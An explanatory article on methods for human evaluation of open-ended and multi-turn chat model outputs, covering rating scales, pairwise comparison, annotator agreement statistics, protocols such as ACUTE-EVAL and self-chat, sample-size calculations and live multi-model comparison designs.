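# Human evaluation of open-ended and multi-turn chat model outputs

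## What is judged, by whom and on what scale

Human evaluation of chat models means asking people to judge what a model writes. A chat model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Some answers can be checked without human judgment, such as sums or computer code that comes with tests. Brainstorming, storytelling and long conversations can't be checked this way, so researchers and AI companies collect opinions from crowdworkers, specialists, recruited panels and the models' own users. Much of the method dates from around 2020, when chatbots were far weaker than those of 2026. Results from that time are still useful evidence about how people judge, but not about what today's models can do.

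A parent asks a chat model for ten ideas for a school fundraiser. This is an open-ended task, meaning a request with many acceptable answers and no answer key. Two good lists need not share a single idea. The parent then refines the list with the model over eight turns (a turn is one message by one speaker), four from each side, and mentions that the hall holds 120 people and that evenings are out. The last reply is a tidy plan for a quiz night with 150 tickets. An annotator (any person who judges model output) who read only that reply would probably score it well. An annotator who had read the earlier turns would know that the plan sells too many tickets for the hall and is set for an evening.

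Open-ended requests are common. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used a language model to sort 37,426 short English messages that people had sent to GPT-4. The model classified 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed, and 15.2% of the open-ended ones asked for brainstorming.

A single score for correctness can also miss what happens between turns. Ding and Tan (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction*, illustrate this with an invented example in which two models respond to a beginner whose program plays no sound. Both models are correct throughout, but only Model B helps the beginner make progress. Model A explains that variable names must stay consistent, and explains the same principle again when the user still does not understand. Model B tells the user which line to find and which two names to compare.

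Usage figures cannot replace a judgement of quality. A user might keep writing because the ideas keep improving, or because every reply needs repair. Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* when discussing prizes that rewarded long chats. They noted that length and frequency of use may reflect how habit-forming a chatbot is more than how good the conversation is.

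### Design choices

Anyone asking people to judge the fundraiser conversation first has to make five decisions. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) reviews all five.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Number of outputs in view | One output by itself, or two side by side |
| Unit of judgement | Each model message (per-turn), or the whole conversation (per-dialogue) |
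| Position of the judge | Someone who took part (participant judge), or someone who only reads (reader judge) |
| Type of annotator | Crowdworker, expert or ordinary user |
| Question | One overall verdict, or several dimensions |

Per-turn judgement shows where a conversation went wrong. In the fundraiser case, it would identify the reply that didn't account for the size of the hall. But a conversation can be worse than its individual replies, as when a model makes the same decent suggestion four times. Per-dialogue judgement can capture this, although it relies on the evaluator's memory. Smith and colleagues cite psychological work in which first impressions (the primacy effect) and the latest items (the recency effect) weigh most in an overall judgement, so weak replies in the middle may lower a model's rating only a little.

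The parent knows what the school needed, while someone reading the transcript has to guess. But readers can judge stored transcripts, so researchers can compare a new model with an old one without collecting the old conversations again. If participants compare two models live, the designer must decide whether the models continue one shared history, keep parallel histories or hold independent conversations.

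Judges can be crowdworkers, experts or ordinary users. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, are easy to recruit, and other researchers can rerun studies that use them. Experts tend to agree more with one another, but they are scarce. Ordinary users are the product's audience, which crowdworkers and experts may not be, and they bring their own needs, though these may not match what the researcher set out to study.

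Asking annotators about more dimensions often yields less extra information than the length of the questionnaire suggests. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers rated 200 written conversations about films on 18 dimensions. Satisfaction, trust and intention to use rose and fell together, and so did accuracy, usefulness and ease of use. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which one general impression influences the answers to supposedly separate questions. Humanness and rapport were less closely tied to that impression, but they were among the dimensions that annotators judged least reliably. The conversations were between two humans, so the finding is more about the questionnaire and the annotators than about any chatbot.

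### Scores and comparisons

In a Likert rating, an annotator scores one output on a short fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator picks the better of two outputs, sometimes with the option of a tie. For example, an annotator could give the parent's list a 4 for usefulness, or compare it with a second model's list and pick one.

Likert ratings are familiar and cheap to collect, but they can fail to separate conversations that differ in quality. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, examined 3,608 conversations between Amazon customers and a prize-winning chatbot of 2018. Users rated how likely they were to talk to it again on a scale of one to five, and 44.0% of the ratings were fives. When an expert reviewed 50 of the conversations rated five, 27 of them received a four or lower. Liang and colleagues also cite internal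 Amazon studies in which users clearly preferred some conversations to others but gave them the same score.

Psychologists had found the same problem with much simpler material. In an absolute identification task, a person hears one tone at a time and says which member of a known set it is. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, call performance "surprisingly poor compared with discrimination of the same stimuli". People who can tell any two neighbouring tones apart still confuse them when they hear them singly and have to name them. Two studies in their table put the limit for pitch at 2.3 bits, or about five tones identified without error. *Autocorrelation in category judgement* gives five as the general limit for a single continuum without an outside reference point. Answers also drift towards the previous item, so an average list of fundraiser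 ideas may score higher right after an excellent one. Conversation quality is much more complex than pitch, so there is little reason to expect people to rate it more consistently.

Why comparing helps is clearest in the model that Thurstone set out in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Each time a person looks at a specimen, its apparent quality lands somewhere around a typical value, sometimes above and sometimes below. The specimen that seems better at that moment wins the comparison. Thurstone's law recovers the gap between the typical values from the share of wins:

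S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the typical values, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each impression fluctuates. The term x₁₂ is the share of wins converted to a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5), and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. If both fluctuations have size 1 and are independent, an output that wins 69% of the time is about 0.71 units better. If a generous mood lifts both outputs together, so that r is 0.5, part of the fluctuation cancels and the same gap of 0.71 produces wins 76% of the time. A Likert rating involves no second output, so the effect of mood can't cancel in this way. Thurstone also described the opposite effect, contrast, in which a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse and exaggerates the gap, though he expected this to be slight for complex material. The Bradley–Terry model, which turns public votes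 into model scores, also infers a gap from a share of wins.

Recent experiments mostly favour comparison too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge legal documents that a model had been instructed to make excellent, good or intermediate. Each lawyer compared documents in pairs for some tasks and scored them on a rubric, a checklist of task-specific points, for others. The comparisons favoured the intended better document 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for the rubric scores, and took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for rubric scoring. This evidence is indirect because a rubric is not a Likert scale. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) is a closer match, although it studied images rather than chat. Experts agreed more when comparing pairs of images than when scoring images singly, on all five dimensions. The advantage was largest for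 overall quality and conception and smallest for colour, which fits the idea that comparison helps most when the criterion is vague.

Pairwise comparison does not always help. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) piloted pairwise questions about whether a reply was reasonable in its context, but annotators struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another, and the study settled on a yes-or-no scale. A comparison also doesn't show how good either reply is, since the winner may be the better of two bad ones. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, reaching 45 for ten.

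### Agreement and kappa

If two annotators judge the same 100 pairs and choose the same output in 70 of them, their percentage agreement is 70%. Some of those matches would happen even if neither had read a word. Cohen's kappa subtracts them. *Beyond kappa* gives the ingredients: the observed agreement P_o, and the agreement P_e that chance would produce if each annotator kept his or her own rate of picking A and B but chose independently of the other. Then

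κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

If each annotator picks A half the time, both pick A by chance in 25% of pairs and both pick B in another 25%, so P_e is 0.50 and kappa is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. If each picks A 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06. The annotators still match on 70 pairs, but in this second case 65 of the matches are on A and only five are on B. Of the 20 pairs in which the first annotator picks B, the second also picks B in five. That is 25%, barely above the second annotator's usual rate of 20%, so knowing one annotator's choice hardly helps predict the other's.

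Kappa's correction for chance can mislead when annotators give the same answer almost every time. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was exactly 0, because an annotator who always says yes would match the other at that rate by chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* summarises critics' objection that kappa gives no credit to experts who pick one answer most of the time because it is usually right. Two careful annotators comparing chat models should both pick the better model often, whereas picking the output on the left of the screen 80% of the time suggests that they are not reading. A report of results should therefore include percentage agreement, kappa and the rate of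 each answer.

Ties also need careful handling. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators per pair judged which of two dialogues would satisfy the user more. They answered "about the same" in 22% of ratings. Excluding ties, they agreed 65.1% of the time, for a kappa of 0.304. Liang and colleagues' two trained researchers reached 0.83 on pairs of chatbot dialogues, with "cannot tell" as a third answer. Part of the difference may be due to their training and to the narrower set of conversations, which were all about films and all with one chatbot.

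Counting only exact matches on a Likert scale can hide agreement between annotators. If a lenient annotator gives three conversations 3, 4 and 5, and a strict one gives them 1, 2 and 3, their scores never match but they rank the conversations identically. Müller and colleagues found this pattern in their film conversations. When their measure required the same absolute score, a single annotator's reliability was zero for most dimensions. When the analysis allowed for each person's strictness, reliability rose to 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for humanness.

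### Reliability, validity and taste

Reliability is whether a result would repeat with the same people on another day, or with other people. Averaging ratings improves it. With about five annotators per conversation, Müller and colleagues' reliability estimates rose to 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.41 for humanness. Agreement between people is also limited by how consistently each person judges. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but if people repeat their own choices only about two-thirds of the time, 65% agreement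 between different people is less worrying than it seems.

A judgement is valid if it measures what matters, and a perfectly repeatable result can still be invalid. When Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker legal documents to reverse which of each pair was longer, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better document was associated with length. This need not be a bias, since longer legal work may well be more thorough. But agreement among the lawyers cannot show whether it is one, because they could all be judging by length. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that evaluators should follow social scientists, who define a concept before they build an instrument and then question whether the instrument captures it. For the fundraiser, "which list is more original?"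 and "which list would you use?" measure different concepts, so a model could do well on only one of them.

Low agreement can have several causes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as inattention or unclear guidelines, from signal, which arises when a task draws on people's own beliefs and experience. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that some answers express no preference at all. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Other answers express a view formed on the spot. An annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Annotators may also interpret the question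 differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may be entirely consistent, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference.

Showing the same items to the same person twice is therefore a good first check, but it is not enough on its own. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and no one's rating of a repeated pair changed by more than one point. Between annotators, the rank correlation was 0.69 for similarity of form but only 0.45 for similarity of meaning. Carelessness is a poor explanation for this disagreement, because each annotator was consistent and they differed mainly on meaning, which is less tangible than form. They may have had different ideas of what makes two texts mean the same thing.

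Such differences show up only with enough annotators. If three people split two to one over a pair of fundraiser lists, the split could reflect a real division of taste or one lapse of attention. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements for every item, in both ratings and comparisons, and often found the annotators widely divided over which of two answers was better. For pairs like that, the result to report is the split, which a majority label would discard.

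## Readers comparing two finished conversations

Before 2019, researchers comparing two chatbots mostly used two designs. In the first, annotators compared two replies to the same message, which was quick but missed faults such as repetition across turns. In the second, annotators chatted with a single bot and rated it on a Likert scale. Because such ratings vary with the annotator and with the bots rated earlier, a team with a new bot had to pay for new ratings of the old ones too. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) combined the two designs by having judges read and compare two whole conversations, one with each bot.

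### The procedure

The researchers gather logs of people talking to model A and of other people talking to model B. These can be existing logs. Li and colleagues took most of theirs, 100 per model, from a 2018 competition and earlier papers. An annotator then sees one log of each model side by side, with the models' messages in colour and the human partners' messages in grey, because the annotator should judge only the models. The annotator answers one question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", and can't choose a tie. The instructions strongly encouraged but didn't require a short written reason, though the researchers dropped annotators who never gave one.

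After many such trials, a binomial test gives the probability that two equally good models would by chance produce a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. Researchers usually call a result significant if that probability is below 5%. With 140 judgements, a split of 83 to 57 is significant (3.5%), but 82 to 58 is not (5.2%).

In the main task, two strangers with a few invented traits ("I'm left handed") got to know each other over only six to eight turns. Human speakers beat the best of the seven bots by just 53% to 47%, probably because such small talk is easy.

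The method's main practical attraction was that researchers could reuse old conversation logs. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) could not run Google's Meena themselves, so they compared Facebook's Blender with it using Meena's published conversations. Annotators preferred Blender for a long conversation, 75% to 25%. But old logs reflect the conditions in which they were collected. Meena's partners were employees who knew which bot they were talking to and typed things like "Hi Meena!", whereas Blender's were crowdworkers. The partner's messages are shown in grey so that annotators will ignore them, but annotators still have to read them to follow the conversation.

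### Tuning the question

Li and colleagues tried 13 question wordings before their main experiments. Three concerned which speaker was more engaging, four which was more interesting, three which sounded more human and three which was more knowledgeable. They collected about 20 annotations for each wording, using the same two conversations each time, one between two humans and one between a human and a weak, repetitive bot. They measured agreement as the share of annotators who gave the more popular answer. Among the questions about interest, agreement ranged from 69.6% for "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" to 86.7% for a wording in which annotators had to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and name the interesting one.

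That range is less impressive than it looks. With 20 votes, the gap between 69.6% and 86.7% is three or four people, which chance could easily produce. The more popular answer always gets at least half the votes, so pure guessing would average about 59% on this measure. Each test also used a single hand-picked pair of conversations, one for the small talk and one for the questions about knowledge. A wording that works when one speaker is plainly worse may work less well for comparing two good models.

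High agreement doesn't show that a question measures what its author intended, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. One wording of the question about knowledge produced 100% agreement. But the losing bot was repetitive as well as ignorant, so annotators may have chosen the better conversationalist, much like the halo effect in ratings of film conversations. A pair in which the duller speaker knew more would have been a better test.

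### Safeguards

Each worker's first comparison was a control with a known answer, in which one conversation was between two humans and the other involved a weak bot. The researchers discarded all judgements from workers who preferred the bot. This removes only about half of the people who click at random, since a guesser has an even chance of passing.

Annotators who choose clearly worse replies can change a result. In *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020) had annotators compare single replies. On one set of prompts, a basic older bot beat Blender by two percentage points. The researchers then found 54 cases where an annotator had chosen a clearly worse reply, all from the same seven annotators, and concluded that the result did not hold.

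The control pair also needs checking. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) made pairs of customer-service conversations by instructing a model to perform at two levels of quality. The majority of three annotators chose the intended winner in only 73% of pairs, and in 62% when judging clear communication. A team that used such pairs as controls without first piloting them on people would exclude careful readers.

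Limiting how many judgements each worker can make stops one busy person with unusual taste from deciding the outcome. Li and colleagues let each worker judge only a few pairs, and found in early trials that this limit mattered for reproducing results.

They also spread the judgements over many different pairs. A hundred conversations from each model make 10,000 possible pairs, and no pair appeared more than once. Having 100 people judge the same pair would have shown which of those two conversations was better, but either could have been far from typical of its model.

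Li and colleagues also ran A/A tests, in which both conversations come from the same model. Readers should choose each side about half the time, and they did in all three tests. A clear preference for the left-hand conversation would have suggested that readers tend to pick that side or that the software had a fault.

### Self-chat

Collecting conversations between people and models takes people's time. In self-chat, one model plays both speakers, so researchers need people only to compare the finished conversations. Roller and colleagues used self-chat to choose among many versions of Blender, with about 140 judgements per pair of versions, and brought in human partners only for the final candidates. In one self-chat comparison, judges preferred a version whose replies had to be at least 20 word-pieces long over one with no minimum, by 83% to 17%.

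In self-chat, no person changes the subject, misunderstands, or mentions halfway through that the school hall holds only 120 people. The model responds only to the kind of message it would write itself. For most of the bots that Li and colleagues tested, this made no difference to the ranking, but a bot from the company Hugging Face won 55% of comparisons with a simple baseline when both had talked to people, and only 26% when each had talked to itself. Its self-chats quickly degenerated, while human partners had apparently prevented this. The opposite error is just as possible, since a model may do well in self-chat and badly with a confused user.

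Self-chat can also produce too little variety. A model that always picks the most likely reply will generate the same conversation every time, so Roller and colleagues started each conversation from a different set of personal traits, topics and opening lines.

### How many judgements are enough

Suppose model A would win 55% of comparisons if the trials went on forever. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level, a study needs

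n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

judgements. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm, the 0.84 to the 80% chance of success (the power), and the 0.05 in the denominator is the distance between 55% and an even split. Because that distance is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the work.

| True win rate | Judgements needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
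| 60% | about 190 |
| 65% | about 85 |
| 75% | about 30 |

With 140 judgements, a study would detect a true 55% preference for one model only about one time in five. That sample size was enough to pick out the large differences between bots in 2020, but it's a weak test for two good models. A non-significant result from a study of that size is poor evidence that the models are equal.

The formula assumes independent judgements, which many studies don't have. In *DiRAFT* (2026), two annotators each judged the same 100 pairs of generated investor calls, giving 200 judgements, but the second annotator's verdict on a pair partly repeats the first's. A standard correction multiplies the required number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per pair and ρ is the correlation between them. The annotators in the customer-service study had an average kappa of 0.35. If ρ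 is about the same, two judgements per pair raise the requirement from 780 to about 1,050, and three raise it to about 1,330. Annotators or conversations that recur across pairs raise it further.

Researchers need more comparisons if they leave ties out of the statistical test, as *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. If a fifth of judgements are ties, it takes 975 comparisons to get 780 decisive votes.

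### Longer conversations and newer models

People still compare whole conversations much as they did in 2019. Chang and colleagues showed six annotators pairs of complete customer-service conversations and required them to choose one from each pair on a single named criterion. On average, two annotators agreed on 67.6% of pairs. Even when both said they were certain, they disagreed in 15% to 32% of cases, depending on the two annotators. The annotators were engineers and researchers at the authors' company, so ordinary customers might disagree more.

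Conversation length has become the main difficulty. In *LearnLM* (2024), a Google study of AI tutors, conversations averaged about ten model replies of 130 to 179 words. A reader comparing Google's tutor with GPT-4o had to read about 3,300 words of tutoring, plus the learner's messages. The experts read one transcript, filled in a questionnaire about it, did the same for the other, and then compared the two. This is manageable, but it makes readers rely on memory, which the side-by-side display was meant to avoid.

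*LearnLM* also improved on the older design in two ways. It had the same person act out one scenario with both models, because unscripted chats tend to wander and leave little to compare. Its analysis also accounted for each expert judging several conversations, instead of treating every verdict as independent.

Other teams shorten the conversations that annotators read. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with human tutors, using conversations of up to 60 turns. In early tests, longer conversations greatly slowed the annotators, who kept going back and forth between the two in each pair. The researchers therefore cut every conversation to its first five turns. Annotators then took 45 to 60 minutes to answer four questions about each of 30 pairs.

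The AI tutor's clearest win was on conciseness, yet its full conversation was longer in 135 of 210 pairs and shorter in only 68. The annotators couldn't have known this, because they saw each conversation cut to five turns.

*HEART* (2026) reduces reading in a different way, by having annotators compare two continuations of the same emotional-support dialogue. They read one history instead of two, but can't see whether either model would have steered the conversation to that point. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) had specialists score each hearing consultation separately on 21 items, then compared the AI's score with the human audiologist's for the same simulated patient. The AI scored higher in all 58 cases, so a side-by-side comparison, which can detect smaller differences, was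 hardly needed.

Researchers now often use a language model to compare large numbers of conversations. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) used GPT-4o on 50,000 pairs, and the model had to pick which conversation in each pair would make the person seeking support feel more heard. People working at the pace of the tutoring study would have needed well over 1,000 hours. *F-Actor* (2026) makes the same case for using a model, based on a much smaller job in which each annotator took 56 minutes on average to rate 60 dialogues.

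When an automatic judge compares the conversations, human readers serve as a check on it, sometimes a limited one. In *Mem-PAL* (2025), two students compared 80 pairs of dialogues. They broadly confirmed the model's verdict but recorded more ties, a difference that would have been hidden if they had been required to pick a winner.

Readers can also disagree with the people who held the conversations. For *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), 189 educators played students in 1,333 pairs of conversations, and about three experts then read each pair. The educators spoke to each model separately, because sending both models identical messages would have hidden how each one leads a lesson. When asked which tutor better served the student's learning goal, the experts ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first, while the educators ranked it level with ChatGPT-4o. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o,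 "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but judged it "not good at all" as a tutor. Google was testing its own product, but neither the educators nor the experts knew which model was which.

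## Ratings by the person who held the conversation

The educators who played students in Google's test were participant judges. A participant knows what he or she wanted and whether the conversation provided it. Suppose the parent planning the fundraiser wanted an event that two volunteers could run, but never typed that. A reader might admire a plan for a fair with twelve stalls, but the parent would know it was no use. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, argue that only the user can judge whether a conversation succeeded. They consider reading excerpts cheaper but probably less reliable.

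Outsiders often disagree with participants. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (Liu, Lange and colleagues, 2023), experts reviewed 60 conversations and judged which replies were appropriate. Their agreement with the participants was moderate, at 0.44 to 0.51, even though appropriateness depends less on private wishes than satisfaction does. Emotions may be even harder for outsiders to judge. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), people labelled the emotions in their own posts, and outside annotators' kappa with those labels ranged from 0 to 0.45.

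*PersonaCUABench* (2026), which concerns AI agents that operate a computer for a user, comes closer to isolating the value of knowing the user's need. A language model that played the user and knew the full need separated successful from failed outputs better than a model judging from outside. Two human annotators, who also judged from outside, agreed more with the outside model than with the one playing the user. The result supports the idea that knowing the need helps, but since the "user" was a model, it isn't evidence that people use this knowledge well.

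Participants' ratings also reflect things that have little to do with the model. A parent who has spent half an hour refining a plan may rate it highly to avoid feeling that the time was wasted, or may resent having needed half an hour. Someone in a bad mood may score everything a point lower. The topic matters too, since a dog lover may enjoy almost any conversation about dogs. People who need help with a tax problem can't choose a topic they enjoy, but crowdworkers in a study sometimes can. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) let them choose what to talk about in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, and 84% of those who passed the quality checks picked something they liked.

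### Scores at the end of a chat

Evaluators usually chat with the model for a minimum number of turns and then give a Likert rating. *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018) used a minimum of five turns and a scale of one to four stars. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019) used a minimum of three turns and also let participants mark individual replies up or down during the chat.

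People use such scales differently. The 2018 study treated each score as the model's quality plus the annotator's bias plus some random variation, and estimated quality and bias together. Suppose a lenient annotator gives bots X and Y four and three stars, and a strict one gives Y and Z two stars and one. Their scores for Y differ by one star, so the strict annotator's scores should go up by one. That puts Z two stars behind X, rather than three as in the raw scores. If the two annotators had no bot in common, nobody could tell whether the second was stricter or had rated worse bots.

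People's scoring habits seem to carry over from one task to another. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tried to predict the scores that 90 people gave to 6,474 replies from AI assistants. Predictions based on the scores the same person had given in other kinds of task had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the actual scores. The correlation was 0.16 for the best generic AI judge, which was given the reply but not the person's past ratings. The carry-over may partly reflect lasting expectations, such as a liking for detail, as well as how strictly each person scores.

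The first system a person talks to can also affect their later scores. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) describes anchoring, the tendency to rely on a single piece of information and keep later estimates close to it. A participant who gives the first bot a 2 may give the next few scores close to 2 as well. Presenting bots in random order spreads this effect evenly across them but doesn't remove it from any participant's scores.

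The pool of raters also changes. Ji and colleagues ran the same study twice on one crowdwork platform, and 69% of workers passed a check for careless rating in the first run but only 56% in the second. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 500 times. Bots tested at different times may therefore be rated by different groups of workers, which is why the organisers of *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022), a chatbot competition, ran all the systems simultaneously. Ji and colleagues also cite an Amazon competition in which employees' ratings averaged 20% lower than customers', although the two groups' overall scores correlated at 0.93.

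Liang and colleagues checked Amazon customers' ratings against expert comparisons. Two researchers judged about 400 pairs of the film conversations, choosing the one that would make them more likely to come back if they were the user. In roughly a third of the pairs, they preferred the conversation with the lower user rating. When the users' ratings were one point apart, the disagreement rate was 45%, close to the 50% expected by chance. It fell to 38% for a gap of two points, 22% for three and 16% for four.

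Liang and colleagues treat the users' scores as noisy data to be cleaned, but the experts were not necessarily right. They could agree closely with each other without knowing what the users had wanted. The two ratings in a pair also usually came from different people, so a one-point gap could just mean that one of them was stricter. Strictness is unlikely to explain reversals between a 1 and a 5, which probably come from careless answers or from something about the experience that the experts couldn't see.

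### The protocol of Ji and colleagues

With enough ratings, it may be possible to tell which of two bots is better, even if the ratings can't show which of two conversations is better. Ji and colleagues designed a protocol based on this idea. An earlier competition had thrown out its live ratings because many of the conversations were senseless or offensive, or didn't follow the instructions.

Crowdworkers each talk to six bots in random order, without knowing which is which. Before each conversation, they type in a topic and record whether they like it, dislike it or have no strong feeling about it. They must send at least ten messages per conversation, and either side may change the subject. Afterwards, they rate how much they agree with seven statements on a scale from 0 to 100, labelled only at the ends ("strongly disagree" and "strongly agree"). The statements cover whether the bot was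 interesting, fun, consistent, fluent, on topic, robotic and repetitive. The researchers reverse the scores for the last two so that higher is always better.

They then standardise each rating x, using the mean m and standard deviation s of all the ratings from that worker:

z = (x − m) / s

If one worker gives three bots 80, 85 and 90, and another gives them 30, 50 and 70, standardising turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. Workers then count equally, however lenient they are and however much of the scale they use. But standardised scores show only how the bots compare with each other, not whether any of them is good.

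One of the six bots is deliberately broken. It ignores the worker's message, picks a random reply from its training data and swaps some of the words, producing lines such as "I i am 4 felicia!" The researchers test whether the worker scored this bot significantly lower than the other five. If not, they discard all the worker's ratings but still pay the worker. Someone who clicks at random on every scale has about a one in twenty chance of passing, compared with one in two for the single control pair in *ACUTE-EVAL*. Someone who gives every bot top marks also fails. Workers can disagree about the five real bots and still pass, because the test only compares ratings from the same worker.

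Ji and colleagues tested ten bots in two runs, using five designs, each with and without an invented personality. They kept 1,075 of 1,525 conversations in the first run and 838 of 1,480 in the second. Each run cost no more than $250. The bots' overall scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969. When they tested each of the 45 pairs of bots for a significant difference, 84% of the conclusions matched across runs, so about seven pairs got a different result the second time.

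The correlation is high partly because the bots differed so much in quality. For the six best bots alone, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.82, and the second- and third-place bots swapped places between runs. Scores for how robotic a bot seemed were also less repeatable, with a correlation of only 0.65 between runs.

Individual ratings were much noisier than these system scores. When two workers who passed the check rated the same set of bots, their ratings most often correlated at between 0.6 and 0.7. Some of that disagreement was legitimate, since the workers had usually talked about different things. Averaging can still turn such ratings into stable scores. Suppose single ratings scatter around a bot's true average with a standard deviation of 1, and the best and worst bots are 0.78 apart, as in the first run. One rating of each would put the better bot ahead only about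 71% of the time. But each bot had about 107 conversations, and an average of 107 ratings scatters by only 1/√107, or about 0.10. With these averages, the best and worst bots would almost never come out in the wrong order. Two bots only 0.1 apart still would nearly a quarter of the time, which fits the swaps near the top.

Only random errors cancel out this way. If most workers give higher marks to a bot that flatters them, a second run on the same platform will reproduce that error, so the 0.969 is evidence of reliability but not of validity.

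Letting workers choose the topic had little effect on the ranking. In a third run, workers had to start from an assigned topic, and the overall scores correlated at 0.984 with those from the first run. However, the best bot's raw scores for consistency and fluency each rose by about five points, so raw scores may not be comparable between studies that use different topics.

### Comparing models live

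A participant can also talk to several models at once and choose between their replies, which makes differences in how people use rating scales less of a problem. Liu and colleagues tried both approaches with four small bots. When participants saw one reply at a time and marked whether it was appropriate, a medium-sized bot came first, with 94% approval. In direct comparisons it lost to a larger version of itself, 39% to 61%. Liu and colleagues suspect that some workers approved everything in the single-bot task, though those results come from only about a dozen conversations per bot. Comparisons are still affected by the order of the replies. Participants chose the first reply on the screen 55% of the time and the second 49% (some versions of the task allowed both).

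Once a conversation goes beyond one exchange, the designer has to decide what each model sees of the earlier turns.

| Design | User's messages | Earlier replies each model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Shared history | Same for every model | The ones the participant chose, whichever model wrote them |
| Parallel histories | Same for every model | Its own |
| Independent conversations | Different for each model | Its own |

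For example, in a conversation of six turns, three from each side, a parent asks models A and B for a fundraising idea. A suggests a quiz night, B suggests a sponsored walk, and the parent prefers the quiz.

With a shared history, the software replaces B's walk with A's quiz in B's record of the conversation. The parent asks how to run the quiz, and both models answer as if they had proposed it. If the parent prefers B's answer, which has teams of six, A has to continue from B's plan when the parent says in the third message that the hall holds 120 people and asks how many teams will fit. Every message fits the history that both models see, but that history includes replies each model did not write.

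*FFAEVAL* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used this design with five bots at a time, giving a point to whichever bot wrote the chosen reply. *GLM-Dialog* (2023) had already treated the choice of reply as the rating. Ma and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid what they call cascading bias. Without a shared history, a bot that loses the first turn receives messages that contradict what it has said, so it answers badly and loses again. A shared history also gives the annotator only one conversation to follow. Annotators took about 250 minutes to judge 2,000 English replies, against 665 minutes when they compared two bots with separate histories, though showing five replies at once must account for much of the difference.

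When Ma and colleagues removed the shared history from a test of five Chinese bots, the test's correlation with ordinary human scores fell from 98.6% to 87.8%, and two of the ten pairs of bots were ranked in the wrong order. The bot chosen first was also significantly more likely to win later turns (p = 0.0016). This second result is weaker evidence of a cascade than it looks, because a better bot would tend to win both early and late anyway.

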